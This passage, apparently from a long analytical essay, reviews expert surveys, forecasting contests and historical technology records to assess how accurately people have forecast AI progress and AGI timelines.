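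Predictions still cluster 10 to 25 years ahead, though less strongly. That window has 36% of them, compared with the roughly 16% expected in any 15-year window if the 78% of predictions that fell within 75 years had been evenly spread. The cluster need not be an error, because if AGI has a constant 3.4% chance of arriving each year, the median arrival date stays about 20 years ahead. Someone who had held that view since the mid-1950s would have given sixty years without AGI a probability of 1/8. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) treats the similarity of old and new predictions as only weak evidence that forecasters ignore what they learn.

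The same article discusses two biases in any such collection. People are more likely to publish a prediction if the date is soon, which probably makes published medians too early by less than a decade. Optimists are also more likely to enter the field, which might make the medians too early by another two decades. A survey can largely avoid the first bias but not the second.

### Four surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who published at leading AI conferences four times. The dates below are those by which the pooled answers give a 50% chance that machines can do every task, or every occupation, better and more cheaply than people.

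| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The latest survey answers date from December 2024, but AI Impacts published them only in September 2026. It invited 19,874 people, received 2,052 replies, and kept 1,580 after removing people invited by mistake, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. AI Impacts' own notice, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which can't be right, because its 2023 survey was much larger.

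In 2016 researchers' median forecast for AI that can do every task was 45 years away, and in 2024 it was 18 years away. If the chance of arrival is the same each year, that chance rose from 1.5% to 3.8% a year. Most of the change came between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period in which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. AI Impacts also expanded the survey from two publication venues to six in 2023, so part of the shift may come from asking different people.

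The survey's response rate was 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) doubted the value of a survey with such a low response rate, since the people who didn't reply may think differently. A large sample doesn't solve this. If 10% of the people invited reply, and half of them expect machines to do every task by 2042, the share of all those invited who expect this could be anywhere from 5% to 95%.

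The best remedy for nonresponse bias is to find out who didn't reply. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that the 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", that respondents were paid, and that the team looked up details of many people who had not answered. People who had been undergraduates in Asia were 84% as likely to reply as the average, and those who did reply expected human-level machines sooner than others did. In 2016, the pooled forecast for machines that could do every task was 30 years among Asian respondents and 74 among North Americans. Correcting for the missing Asian researchers would make the forecast earlier, though probably not by much.

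The 2024 sample probably also has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its names. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 prominent researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) and found that those in universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those in the companies. A sample of everyone who works on AI might therefore give an earlier date than 2042, though it would still include only people who chose to work on AI.

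### Every task or every occupation

The most serious problem is the difference between the last two columns of the table. AI Impacts asks some respondents about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and asks others when every occupation will be fully automatable. It assigns the questions at random, so no respondent contradicts themselves, but the two groups should give similar answers on average.

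An occupation is made up of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do every occupation, so for any year *t*

P(every occupation by *t*) ≥ P(every task by *t*)

The occupation date should therefore be no later than the task date. It was 56 years later in 2024 and 105 years later in 2022. Slow adoption by businesses cannot explain the gap, because both questions are about what machines could do, whether or not anyone uses them. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so large, though definitions and wording may contribute. One possible reason is that the occupation group first gives dates for particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, which may make the obstacles easier to imagine than the words "every task" do. It is unclear which answer is better, since the concrete examples might make people more careful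 or might just make them fixate on hard cases.

For the 2023 survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 10% chance of machines doing every task by 2027 and every occupation by 2037. A constant annual hazard matched to each median in the table would give 11% and 10% by those years, so respondents answered roughly as if the annual hazard were 2.8% when asked about tasks and 0.7% when asked about occupations. If the 2024 answers have the same shape, the chance within ten years is 32% for tasks and 9% for occupations. Someone told only that "researchers expect human-level AI by 2042" would not know that asking about occupations instead of tasks would have cut the ten-year probability by more than two-thirds.

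Forecasts also depend on how surveys define the AI. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (posted online in 2025), Müller and Bostrom report surveying several groups of specialists in 2012 and 2013 about machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. This is a much lower bar than doing every task, and the median respondent expected machines to meet it around 2040 to 2050, earlier than the 2061 date from AI Impacts' first survey. Sarma and colleagues mistakenly attach this older wording to the 2023 survey, which makes its 2047 date look like a forecast of something easier.

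Even with one question, the median depends on how the analyst combines the answers. Each respondent to AI Impacts' main questions gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the analyst must fit a probability curve to each set of three pairs and then pool the curves, and that both steps require judgement. Suppose three people each assume that AI has a constant chance of arriving per year, with medians of 10, 20 and 200 years. The middle answer is 20 years, but averaging their probabilities gives even odds after about 25 years, and averaging their medians gives about 77 years. This choice matters more when people disagree more, and AI experts disagree a great deal. Sarma and colleagues report the answers to a 2025 question about whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set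 of famous mathematics problems, by 2040. A quarter of experts gave a probability of about 81% or more, and another quarter gave 30% or less.

### Milestones that have come due

The surveys also ask about narrower tasks, some of which people can now check. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the 2016 survey, gives pooled dates for 32 of them. Here are nine whose outcomes are fairly easy to judge:

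| Task | Even odds by | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | DeepMind's Agent57, 2020 | 5 years early |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | OpenAI's Codex, 2021 | 3 years early |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2026 | ChatGPT and GPT-4, 2022–2023 | 3 years early |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | DeepSeekMath-V2, 2025 | 25 years early |
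| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | Pluribus beat professionals, 2019 | About right |
| Translate as well as an amateur fluent in both languages | 2024 | Language models, about 2023 | About right |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players half the time, seeing only the screen | 2022 | AlphaStar beat nearly all players in 2019, with extra information | Disputed |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | No robot could by then | Late |
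| Assemble any Lego set from its instructions | 2024 | No robot could by then | Late |

Machines did four of the nine tasks in the table early and two roughly on time. Two are late, and one, StarCraft, is disputed. The Putnam result makes the forecasters look worse than they should, because a task forecast for 2050 can be in the table now only if machines did it early. Excluding StarCraft, seven tasks were due by 2026, and machines did five of them by the forecast date. If each date was a fair median, five or more successes out of seven would happen 23% of the time, so this result is no evidence of a general bias, especially since advances in language models produced three of the five successes.

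The kind of task seems to matter more than the average error. Both late tasks need robot hands, while every early task needs only a computer. The largest miss, 25 years, was in competition mathematics at a level very few people reach. Assuming a constant hazard, the 2016 forecast implied about an 18% chance of this result by the end of 2025, a surprise of 2.5 bits. The error is less surprising than its size suggests because the forecast had a wide spread.

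Not all of the 2023 forecasts can be checked yet. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives at least even odds that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch, download and fine-tune a language model by itself, and write a song that people could not tell from a popular musician's new work. By 2026, coding agents could already do much of the first two, ahead of schedule, but whether AI has met the song milestone is disputed because the result depends on who listens and how closely. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that respondents expected AI to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal in 22 years, or about 2045. That date already looks much too late because AI systems had solved several open problems by early 2026, even if those proofs would not have met the journal standard.

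### A panel that gives 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys the same group of specialists in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. It also surveys superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate forecasts on general questions. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the April and May 2026 round, which defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

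The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year is 2047. People often quote 2050 without the condition. Including the 20% chance that it never happens this century reduces the probability by 2050 to about 40%, and moves the date for even odds to about 2058. (This is approximate, because medians of separate answers do not multiply exactly.)

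The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives a later date than the 2042 in AI Impacts' survey, even though the panel answered sixteen months later and its definition leaves out physical work. The two surveys differ in their respondents, formats and conditions. AI Impacts asks people to assume that science continues without major disruption, which makes its date earlier than an unconditional forecast would be. The institute asks when most panellists will agree that AGI exists, and they might take years to agree. Forecasts of what panellists will say have already been confused with forecasts of what will happen. According to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised a report that had presented the share of panellists expected to choose a scenario as the probability of that scenario.

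Among experts on the panel who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the share who thought AI would most likely rank with electricity as a "technology of the century" by 2040 rose from 38% to 53%. Their average rating of AI's expected impact rose only from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale. Some independent forecasters have moved much further. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that could replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. The institute's panel has tended to underestimate short-run progress on benchmarks, which is some reason to think its long-run dates are also too late.

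### Do the surveys ask about machines unlike people?

None of these targets specifies how the machine works. This helps anyone who only wants a date, because a system that does every task counts whatever its design. But respondents may bring their own assumptions about design. When an interviewer asked researchers about machines "roughly as good as humans", Pei Wang took this to mean an AI that processes information by roughly the same principles as a person, even if its abilities differed. Nils Nilsson took it to mean machines that could do about 80% of human jobs. AI Impacts quotes both in its article on accuracy and notes that a short survey would have recorded two dates without revealing the misunderstanding.

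The later surveys settle this ambiguity in Nilsson's favour by defining the target through work. They measure every machine against a list of human tasks, which suits a machine with a human-like range of abilities better than one with uneven abilities. A system could transform science and still fail the test because it could not plumb a bathroom. A commenter on AI Impacts' 2023 survey results argued that AI could kill everyone before it met either of the survey's definitions. Respondents who expect very uneven machines should give a late date for "every task", which a reader could easily mistake for a belief that AI will stay weak.

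In October 2026, the publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers and asked whether current methods are enough to reach AGI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, gives the results. About 52% thought AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19% thought current methods are enough, and 26% thought they might be. Yet 22% said AGI already exists, and another 44% expected it within five years. The poll defined AGI as a system that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, which is a lower bar than AI Impacts uses.

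At least 19 of the 103 expect both a fundamental breakthrough and AGI within five years, assuming nobody who thinks AGI already exists also thinks it still needs a breakthrough. Lindy's law gives an advance as large as the transformer only a 36% chance of arriving in that time, before allowing for the years needed to exploit it. These researchers must either expect discoveries to come faster than they have in the past or mean something smaller than the transformer by "fundamental". The poll included a rare question about method, but it did not cover which of these explanations applies or whether the breakthrough would make AI more like a human mind or less.

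## Forecasting contests with known outcomes

In a forecasting contest, people give probabilities for results only a year or a few years away, and the organisers compare the forecasts with what happens. Nobody can yet do this with a survey answer of 2042 for AI's arrival. Several contests since 2021 have covered AI. Forecasters mostly underestimated AI's performance on benchmarks, but they sometimes overestimated what AI could do, especially when the work was done in a laboratory rather than on a computer.

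### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores AI systems would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June in each of the next four years. MATH consists of competition maths problems that the system must answer without a list of options. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions, from high-school to postgraduate level. The third benchmark tests whether a system can recognise actions in videos, and the fourth tests whether it can recognise objects in pictures altered to fool it. Between 60 and 70 people took part through the forecasting platform Hypermind, which pooled their probabilities.

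| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered pictures | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% confidence intervals. When the contest began, the best MATH score was 6.9%, and the forecasters did not expect it to pass 50% until 2025. Steinhardt had thought even that pace was surprisingly fast.

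The size of the MATH error was partly luck. Google researchers announced the 50.3% score, from their Minerva model, on the day the question closed, and the best earlier score was about 7%. If they had waited one more day, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The error in timing is a fairer measure, because models passed 50% about three years earlier than forecast and a day's delay would hardly have changed that.

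Flaws in the contest might explain the miss. The prizes averaged about $20 per person per question, and Hypermind's software limited how widely people could spread their probabilities. But Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast by Samotsvety, a group with a good record, which used software without that limit. It forecast the MATH score for 2026, and 50.3% was already at about the 75th percentile of its distribution.

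A more likely explanation is that researchers had tried only a few models on MATH, so forecasters had hardly any trend to extend. They could still have looked at how scores had changed on other new benchmarks. On LAMBADA, an earlier language test, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Someone who gave a similar jump on MATH a one in ten chance would have had 3.3 bits of surprise when it happened.

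Forecasts made after Minerva were much more accurate. Steinhardt (2023) reports in *AI forecasting two years in* that scores in June 2023 were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. These were at the 41st and 66th percentiles of the forecasts he had published a year earlier. The pooled forecast on Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter predictions, did slightly better than his. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but again greatly underestimated the MMLU score.

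Steinhardt had also published his reasoning, which listed ways to raise the MATH score, such as training on more mathematics, prompting the model to reason in better steps, and choosing better among its attempted answers. He could easily imagine a gain of 14 points from these, and the actual gain was 19. He later guessed that about eight points came from training the model on step-by-step solutions and most of the rest from GPT-4 being larger and better trained. He had anticipated most of the sources, though he forgot that a larger model would also learn from more data. He could list these because the next record-holder was almost certain to be another language model.

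### The Persuasion Tournament

The largest test of two- to three-year AI forecasts comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants debated for four months and had incentives to share their best arguments, but neither group changed the other's views much. The organisers asked 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and 38 had known answers by mid-2025.

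Four of those questions were about what AI could do. Three were about the benchmarks MATH, MMLU and QuALITY (a reading test with long passages). The fourth was about when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. An AI reached that standard in July 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities, and the surprise in bits is calculated from them.

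| Outcome | Superforecasters | Surprise | Experts | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 3.4 | 21.4% | 2.2 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 3.8 | 25% | 2.0 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 2.3 | 43.5% | 1.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 5.4 | 8.6% | 3.5 |
| Total, before rounding | | 15.0 | | 9.0 |

To judge whether 15 bits is a lot, one needs to know what a good forecaster would score. The percentages most naturally mean the chance of a result at least as high, or as early, as the real one. For a calibrated forecaster, that chance *u* is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, so the average surprise per question is

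∫₀¹ −log₂ *u* d*u* = 1/ln 2 ≈ 1.44 bits

A calibrated forecaster should therefore expect a total of about 5.8 bits on four questions. If the questions were independent, such a forecaster would reach the experts' total of 9.0 bits or more about 13% of the time, which is ordinary bad luck, but would reach the superforecasters' 15.0 or more only 0.8% of the time. The six-bit difference would favour the experts' probabilities over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1.

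But questions about AI are seldom independent, and these four were closely linked. The same language models took all three written tests, and the olympiad result also came from language models, which had learned to reason at length before answering. If the four were effectively one question, the right figure would be the average surprise, which was 3.7 bits for superforecasters and 2.2 for experts. A calibrated forecaster would do that badly about 7% and 21% of the time, and the evidence in favour of the experts would shrink from 65 to 1 to less than 3 to 1. The true strength of the evidence is somewhere between the figures for four independent questions and those for a single question. The superforecasters probably were too pessimistic about AI, but the evidence for this is much weaker than four independent failures would be.

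The superforecasters had some warning, and one participant cited the miss on MATH in Steinhardt's contest as a reason not to underestimate future progress. Steinhardt reports that the superforecasters' first-round forecasts for 2024 gave only a 5% chance of a MATH score above 55%. He says they raised their forecasts after Minerva, but the new forecasts were still too low.

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. So their error on AI did not come from a general belief that technology moves slowly.

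### Did people beat simple rules?

Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The median forecasts were more accurate than individual ones by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that these medians beat predicting no change, but none that they beat extending the trend.

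That result covers all subjects together and is a poor guide to AI. The no-change rule would have predicted no olympiad gold and a MATH score of about 50% in 2024, though models had reached nearly 70% by mid-2023. Extending the trend is difficult on a new benchmark because it is often unclear what the trend is. A straight line through the MATH scores of August 2021 and June 2022 reaches 100% around the middle of 2023, which is 30 points too high, while the no-change rule was 19 points too low.

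A later survey allows a direct comparison on AI questions. Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast the best scores at the end of that year. They were recruited mainly through the newsletter and social media posts of AI Digest, a project that explains AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results. The starting scores below include those of o3, which OpenAI announced while the survey was being prepared or shortly before many people answered.

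| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | Result | Error of forecast | Error of "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; a human expert baseline scores 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 7 points | 9 points |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20 points | 47 points |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 13 points | 48 points |
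| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1 point | 17 points |

The median forecast beat the no-change rule on all five benchmarks. On the four scored in per cent, its average error was about 10 points, compared with 30 for the rule. On Cybench, some forecasters had expected companies to avoid publishing scores that made their models look dangerous, and others had judged that the tasks were hard but had not extrapolated the existing trend.

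SWE-bench Verified was the only benchmark on which the forecast was too high, and flaws in the test probably explain part of the error. OpenAI audited 138 of its 500 problems in February 2026 and found that at least 59% of those had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole test. A model that solved every problem correctly, without having seen the expected solutions in training, would have scored at most about 84%.

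The survey's worst error was its median forecast of $16 billion for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which turned out to be $30.4 billion. The survey had given forecasters a starting figure of $4.7 billion that was several months out of date. A better figure was about $6.4 billion, and applying the growth rate implied by the median forecast to it gives $22 billion, which closes about two-fifths of the gap. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth, even though half of these forecasters expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

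They did better on OpenAI's own risk ratings. The median forecaster gave the hacking rating a 60% chance of rising, the rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons 30%, and the autonomy rating 65%. All three of these ratings rose. The total surprise was 3.1 bits, compared with the average of 2.8 bits implied by the forecasts. But public concern rose less than the forecasters expected. About 0.6% of Americans named computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, while the median forecast was 2%.

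### Forecasts that expected too much

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published AI 2027, a detailed scenario in which AI fully automates coding and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. Early the next year the group compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with events, dividing actual progress by predicted progress for each measure. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts the overall pace of progress at about 65% of the predicted pace.

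That figure depends on how they averaged. Averages over categories of prediction gave 58% to 66%. The 15 individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of them were about computing power, which the authors thought less informative about AI's abilities. At 65% of the predicted pace, the events the scenario places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, because the 21 months from April 2025 to the start of 2027 become 32 and the 33 months to the end of 2027 become 51. At 84% the events would end in mid-2028, and at 58% around the start of 2030. The authors also expect growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which moves their own estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

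The accuracy of the predictions varied widely between measures. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. METR's time horizon, the length of coding task that AI can complete, grew at either 66% or 104% of the predicted pace. The 66% figure comes from a comparison with a published graph that contained an error, and the 104% figure from a comparison with a corrected version of the authors' model.

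Some of the shortfall comes from a revised starting point. The scenario includes estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research. After the scenario was published, METR reported a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI tools. The AI Futures Project then lowered its estimate for early 2025, and by the end of the year it thought AI had only reached the level it had originally assumed for the start. In replies under the post, it concedes that this arguably makes the grade too harsh, since AI had improved a good deal during the year. One of the graders wrote in a discussion on Second Thoughts that revenue had since moved further ahead of the scenario and valuation was about on track.

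The 65% is useful but doesn't test calibration, because a scenario is one path without probabilities, and nobody can calculate how surprised its authors should have been. They graded their own work, although they published each prediction with its result. Their expected dates moved later during 2025, then earlier again. In early 2026 one author, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave 2029 as his median for full coding automation, and another, Eli Lifland, gave the early 2030s. Later that year, Lifland and colleagues gave 2027 for AI that could replace AI researchers.

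Forecasters were also too optimistic about a laboratory trial, for which they did give numbers in advance. Active Site, a nonprofit, recruited 153 novices and gave them eight weeks to complete three tasks used in reconstructing a virus: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. It randomly assigned half to use only the internet and half to use the internet plus language models available in mid-2025. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports what 77 forecasters expected.

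| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median of 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median of 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Novices who completed all three tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

These percentages represent about five people in the first group and four in the second, too few to measure precisely how much the models helped or hindered. But chance does not explain the forecasters' error. If the true success rate with language models had been 16%, the probability of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been below 1%. Most forecasters had expected that if models could explain laboratory work, they would make a beginner much better at doing it.

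Superforecasters were the most accurate group here, whereas on the tournament's AI questions they had done worse than the experts. This may be because in both cases they expected less from AI than the specialists did, which helped when AI made little difference and hurt when it improved quickly. That explanation is simpler than supposing that they understand biology better than mathematics. These results alone can't distinguish skill from a habit of giving low forecasts.

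After learning the results, forecasters expected 7% of novices with language models to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. The middle half of the answers for 2026 ran from 6% to 7.5%. In a group of 77, that is a difference of about one person succeeding, so the forecasters agreed more closely than such a small trial could justify.

Metaculus has a longer record of changing dates. Its question on "weakly general AI" requires a single system to pass four tests: a demanding conversation test, two written tests and an old video game. In early 2024 the median date was around 2026. In July 2026 it was August 2028, so the median wait was still about two years. A constant yearly chance of success would produce this pattern. If the median wait is two years, that chance is 29%, and the probability of two and a half years without success is 42%. The change of date is therefore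 weak evidence that the earlier forecasters were wrong. The date may also have moved partly because companies have little reason to put one model through all four tests.

Metaculus has also analysed its AI questions as a group and reports that its pooled forecasts clearly beat naive baselines. On yes-or-no questions, the forecasts had a Brier score of 0.207. This is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so perfect forecasts score 0 and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The crowd did about as well as a forecaster who always says 71% and is right 71% of the time, which scores about 0.206.

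Informal predictions are harder to interpret. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly collection, finds that predictions about 2025 mostly overestimated AI, but notes that striking short-term predictions tend to come from the people who expect the most from AI. The State of AI Report, an annual industry review, has graded 69 of its own forecasts as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Without probabilities, the 48% hit rate is not enough to judge the forecasters' skill, because it also depends on how hard the questions were.

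### Forecasts that came due early

Some forecasts from the past two years already look too slow. In January 2026, one forecaster published predictions for the year, but wrote that the time-horizon forecast seemed "clearly too conservative" by early March. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), the same forecaster also reconsiders a prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. The prediction had seemed wrong after AI systems proved dozens of obscure theorems, but the result was more ambiguous on a closer look.

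The forecasts of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel can be tested even more directly, because one of its questions was when AI would overtake superforecasters at forecasting. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. The institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, compares language models' forecasts with those superforecasters made in 2024.

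Extending the trend gave an earlier date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters, with models improving by about 0.016 a year. At that rate, models would match superforecasters around late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. In July 2026 the institute announced that models had caught up. If that is right, the linear extrapolation was more accurate than the forecasts of every group on the panel.

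The claim is in dispute. *The copier line* (2026), an independent analysis of more than 400,000 forecasts, questions what the benchmark's scores on prediction-market questions measure. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* also objects, pointing out that professional forecasters still beat language models by a large margin in Metaculus's quarterly contests. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer. But the comparison does have a problem, because the people answered their questions in 2024 and the newest models answered different ones. The institute plans a new round with superforecasters, which should provide better evidence than either side has now.

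### From known benchmarks to a new kind of system

The contests suggest that a well-informed group can forecast an established benchmark a year ahead with an error of perhaps 10 percentage points, and that its errors grow over two or three years, usually because it underestimates progress. This skill depends on having the right information. The forecasters in 2025 had a current score, an upper limit and several generations of similar models to compare. Steinhardt could add up likely improvements because he knew how people built the models.

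Forecasters would have none of this for a new kind of AI. The closest case in these contests is MATH in 2021, when there were only a few poor results and no trend. The forecast was wrong by three years on an event less than a year away. Forecasting a new paradigm would be harder still, because the MATH test already existed and Minerva, the system that sharply raised the score, was a language model. Once Minerva had produced a good score, forecasts for the following year were accurate. If a new kind of system follows the same pattern, forecasters will do badly until its first good results and much better afterwards. Sarma and colleagues recommend frequent contests on milestones six to 24 months away, which would be most useful after those first results.

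The contests have not shown whose long-range forecasts to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about long-run risks. In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to do every task before 2030 forecast benchmarks about as well as people who expected it later. Epoch AI has a good explanation, which is that two people can agree about next year's scores and still disagree about how far high scores are from AGI. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on short-range questions about politics and economics, and *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* notes that there is little evidence that their advantage extends to technical subjects.

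Widening the range of possible dates for AI is a safer way to correct for past forecasting mistakes than moving every date earlier. Earlier dates would have improved the forecasts for mathematics tests but worsened those for the laboratory trial. The direction of the error depended on what language models were good at, and a machine built on other principles could have different strengths.

One tournament question, whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, comes closer to the arrival of AGI. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does affirm it, the surprise will be 6.6 bits for superforecasters and 3.5 for experts, and the result will favour the experts by nine to one. If he does not, the result will favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to one, because both groups thought this outcome much more likely.

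## Long records of technological progress

Forecasting contests on AI cover only a few years, but some technologies have records that go back decades or centuries. Researchers can use these records to count how often a steady trend suddenly jumped and to measure how quickly extrapolations go wrong. Few of the technologies relate to intelligence, but several records include a complete change of method, such as the switch from ships to aeroplanes.

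### Jumps measured in years of progress

It is hard to compare a jump in the length of bridges with a jump in the power of explosives. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group updated until 2020, solves this by converting each jump into years of earlier progress. Suppose that a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. If an invention takes it to 800, it has gained 200, or 100 years of progress at the old rate. Five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. In general,

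discontinuity = (new level − last level) / earlier yearly gain − years since the last level

AI Impacts calls a jump moderate if it equals 10 to 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and large if it equals more. It calls a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new value obviously broke from it, which is a matter of judgement. It examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps of at least ten years, 39 of them large. Most came in trends so irregular that it was unclear what to expect next. Only 14 jumps, produced by ten events, were both large and robust.

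*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes ten abrupt jumps in technological progress: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental missile, and a superconductor discovered in 1987. Nuclear weapons were the most extreme. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from half the strength of TNT to twice its strength, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT, a jump equal to some 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

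Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large, robust jump. That share is not AI's chance of a jump, because AI Impacts looked for technologies that seemed likely to have jumped. It treats the share as a "loose upper bound" for similar trends. The rate also depends on whether jumps are counted per trend, per data point or per year. In an average trend, large, robust jumps made up 1.4% of new data points and came about once in a thousand years, which would give a 1% chance of one in the next decade. But the yearly rate is a poor guide to AI, because companies spend billions of dollars a year on AI, while some of the records span millennia in which hardly anyone was trying to improve the thing measured.

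Measuring in years also makes jumps look small in fast-moving fields. A quantity that doubles every seven months grows more than 100,000-fold in ten years. If an AI system improved a thousandfold overnight, that would be ten doublings, or just under six years of progress. The jump would fall short of a moderate discontinuity, although few people would call it continuous.

The shape of the assumed trend can matter just as much. If ships had been growing at a steady rate, the *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time. But the growth of the Royal Navy's largest ships had been accelerating, and measured against that trend, the *Great Eastern* was 11 or 13 years ahead.

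Some of the large jumps were predictable. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for sixteen years, but none of that progress counted towards the record until one could fly far enough to cross. The missile is an even clearer case, because an unpowered object must travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the ocean at all. Nobody could have forecast that jump from the Atlantic record alone, but Grace points out that anyone who had followed the speed of rockets could have.

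Other breakthroughs changed the pace of progress more than the level. The maximum temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the discoveries of the late 1980s and by 5.7 degrees a year after them. The number of books produced in western Europe doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years soon after it. Similarly, AI may have switched to deep learning without a large jump in measured performance. AlexNet's win in the 2012 image recognition contest persuaded much of the field to make the switch, but AI Impacts found that it was not a jump equal to ten years of progress at the earlier rate. This comparison is weak because the contest had only two earlier years of results.

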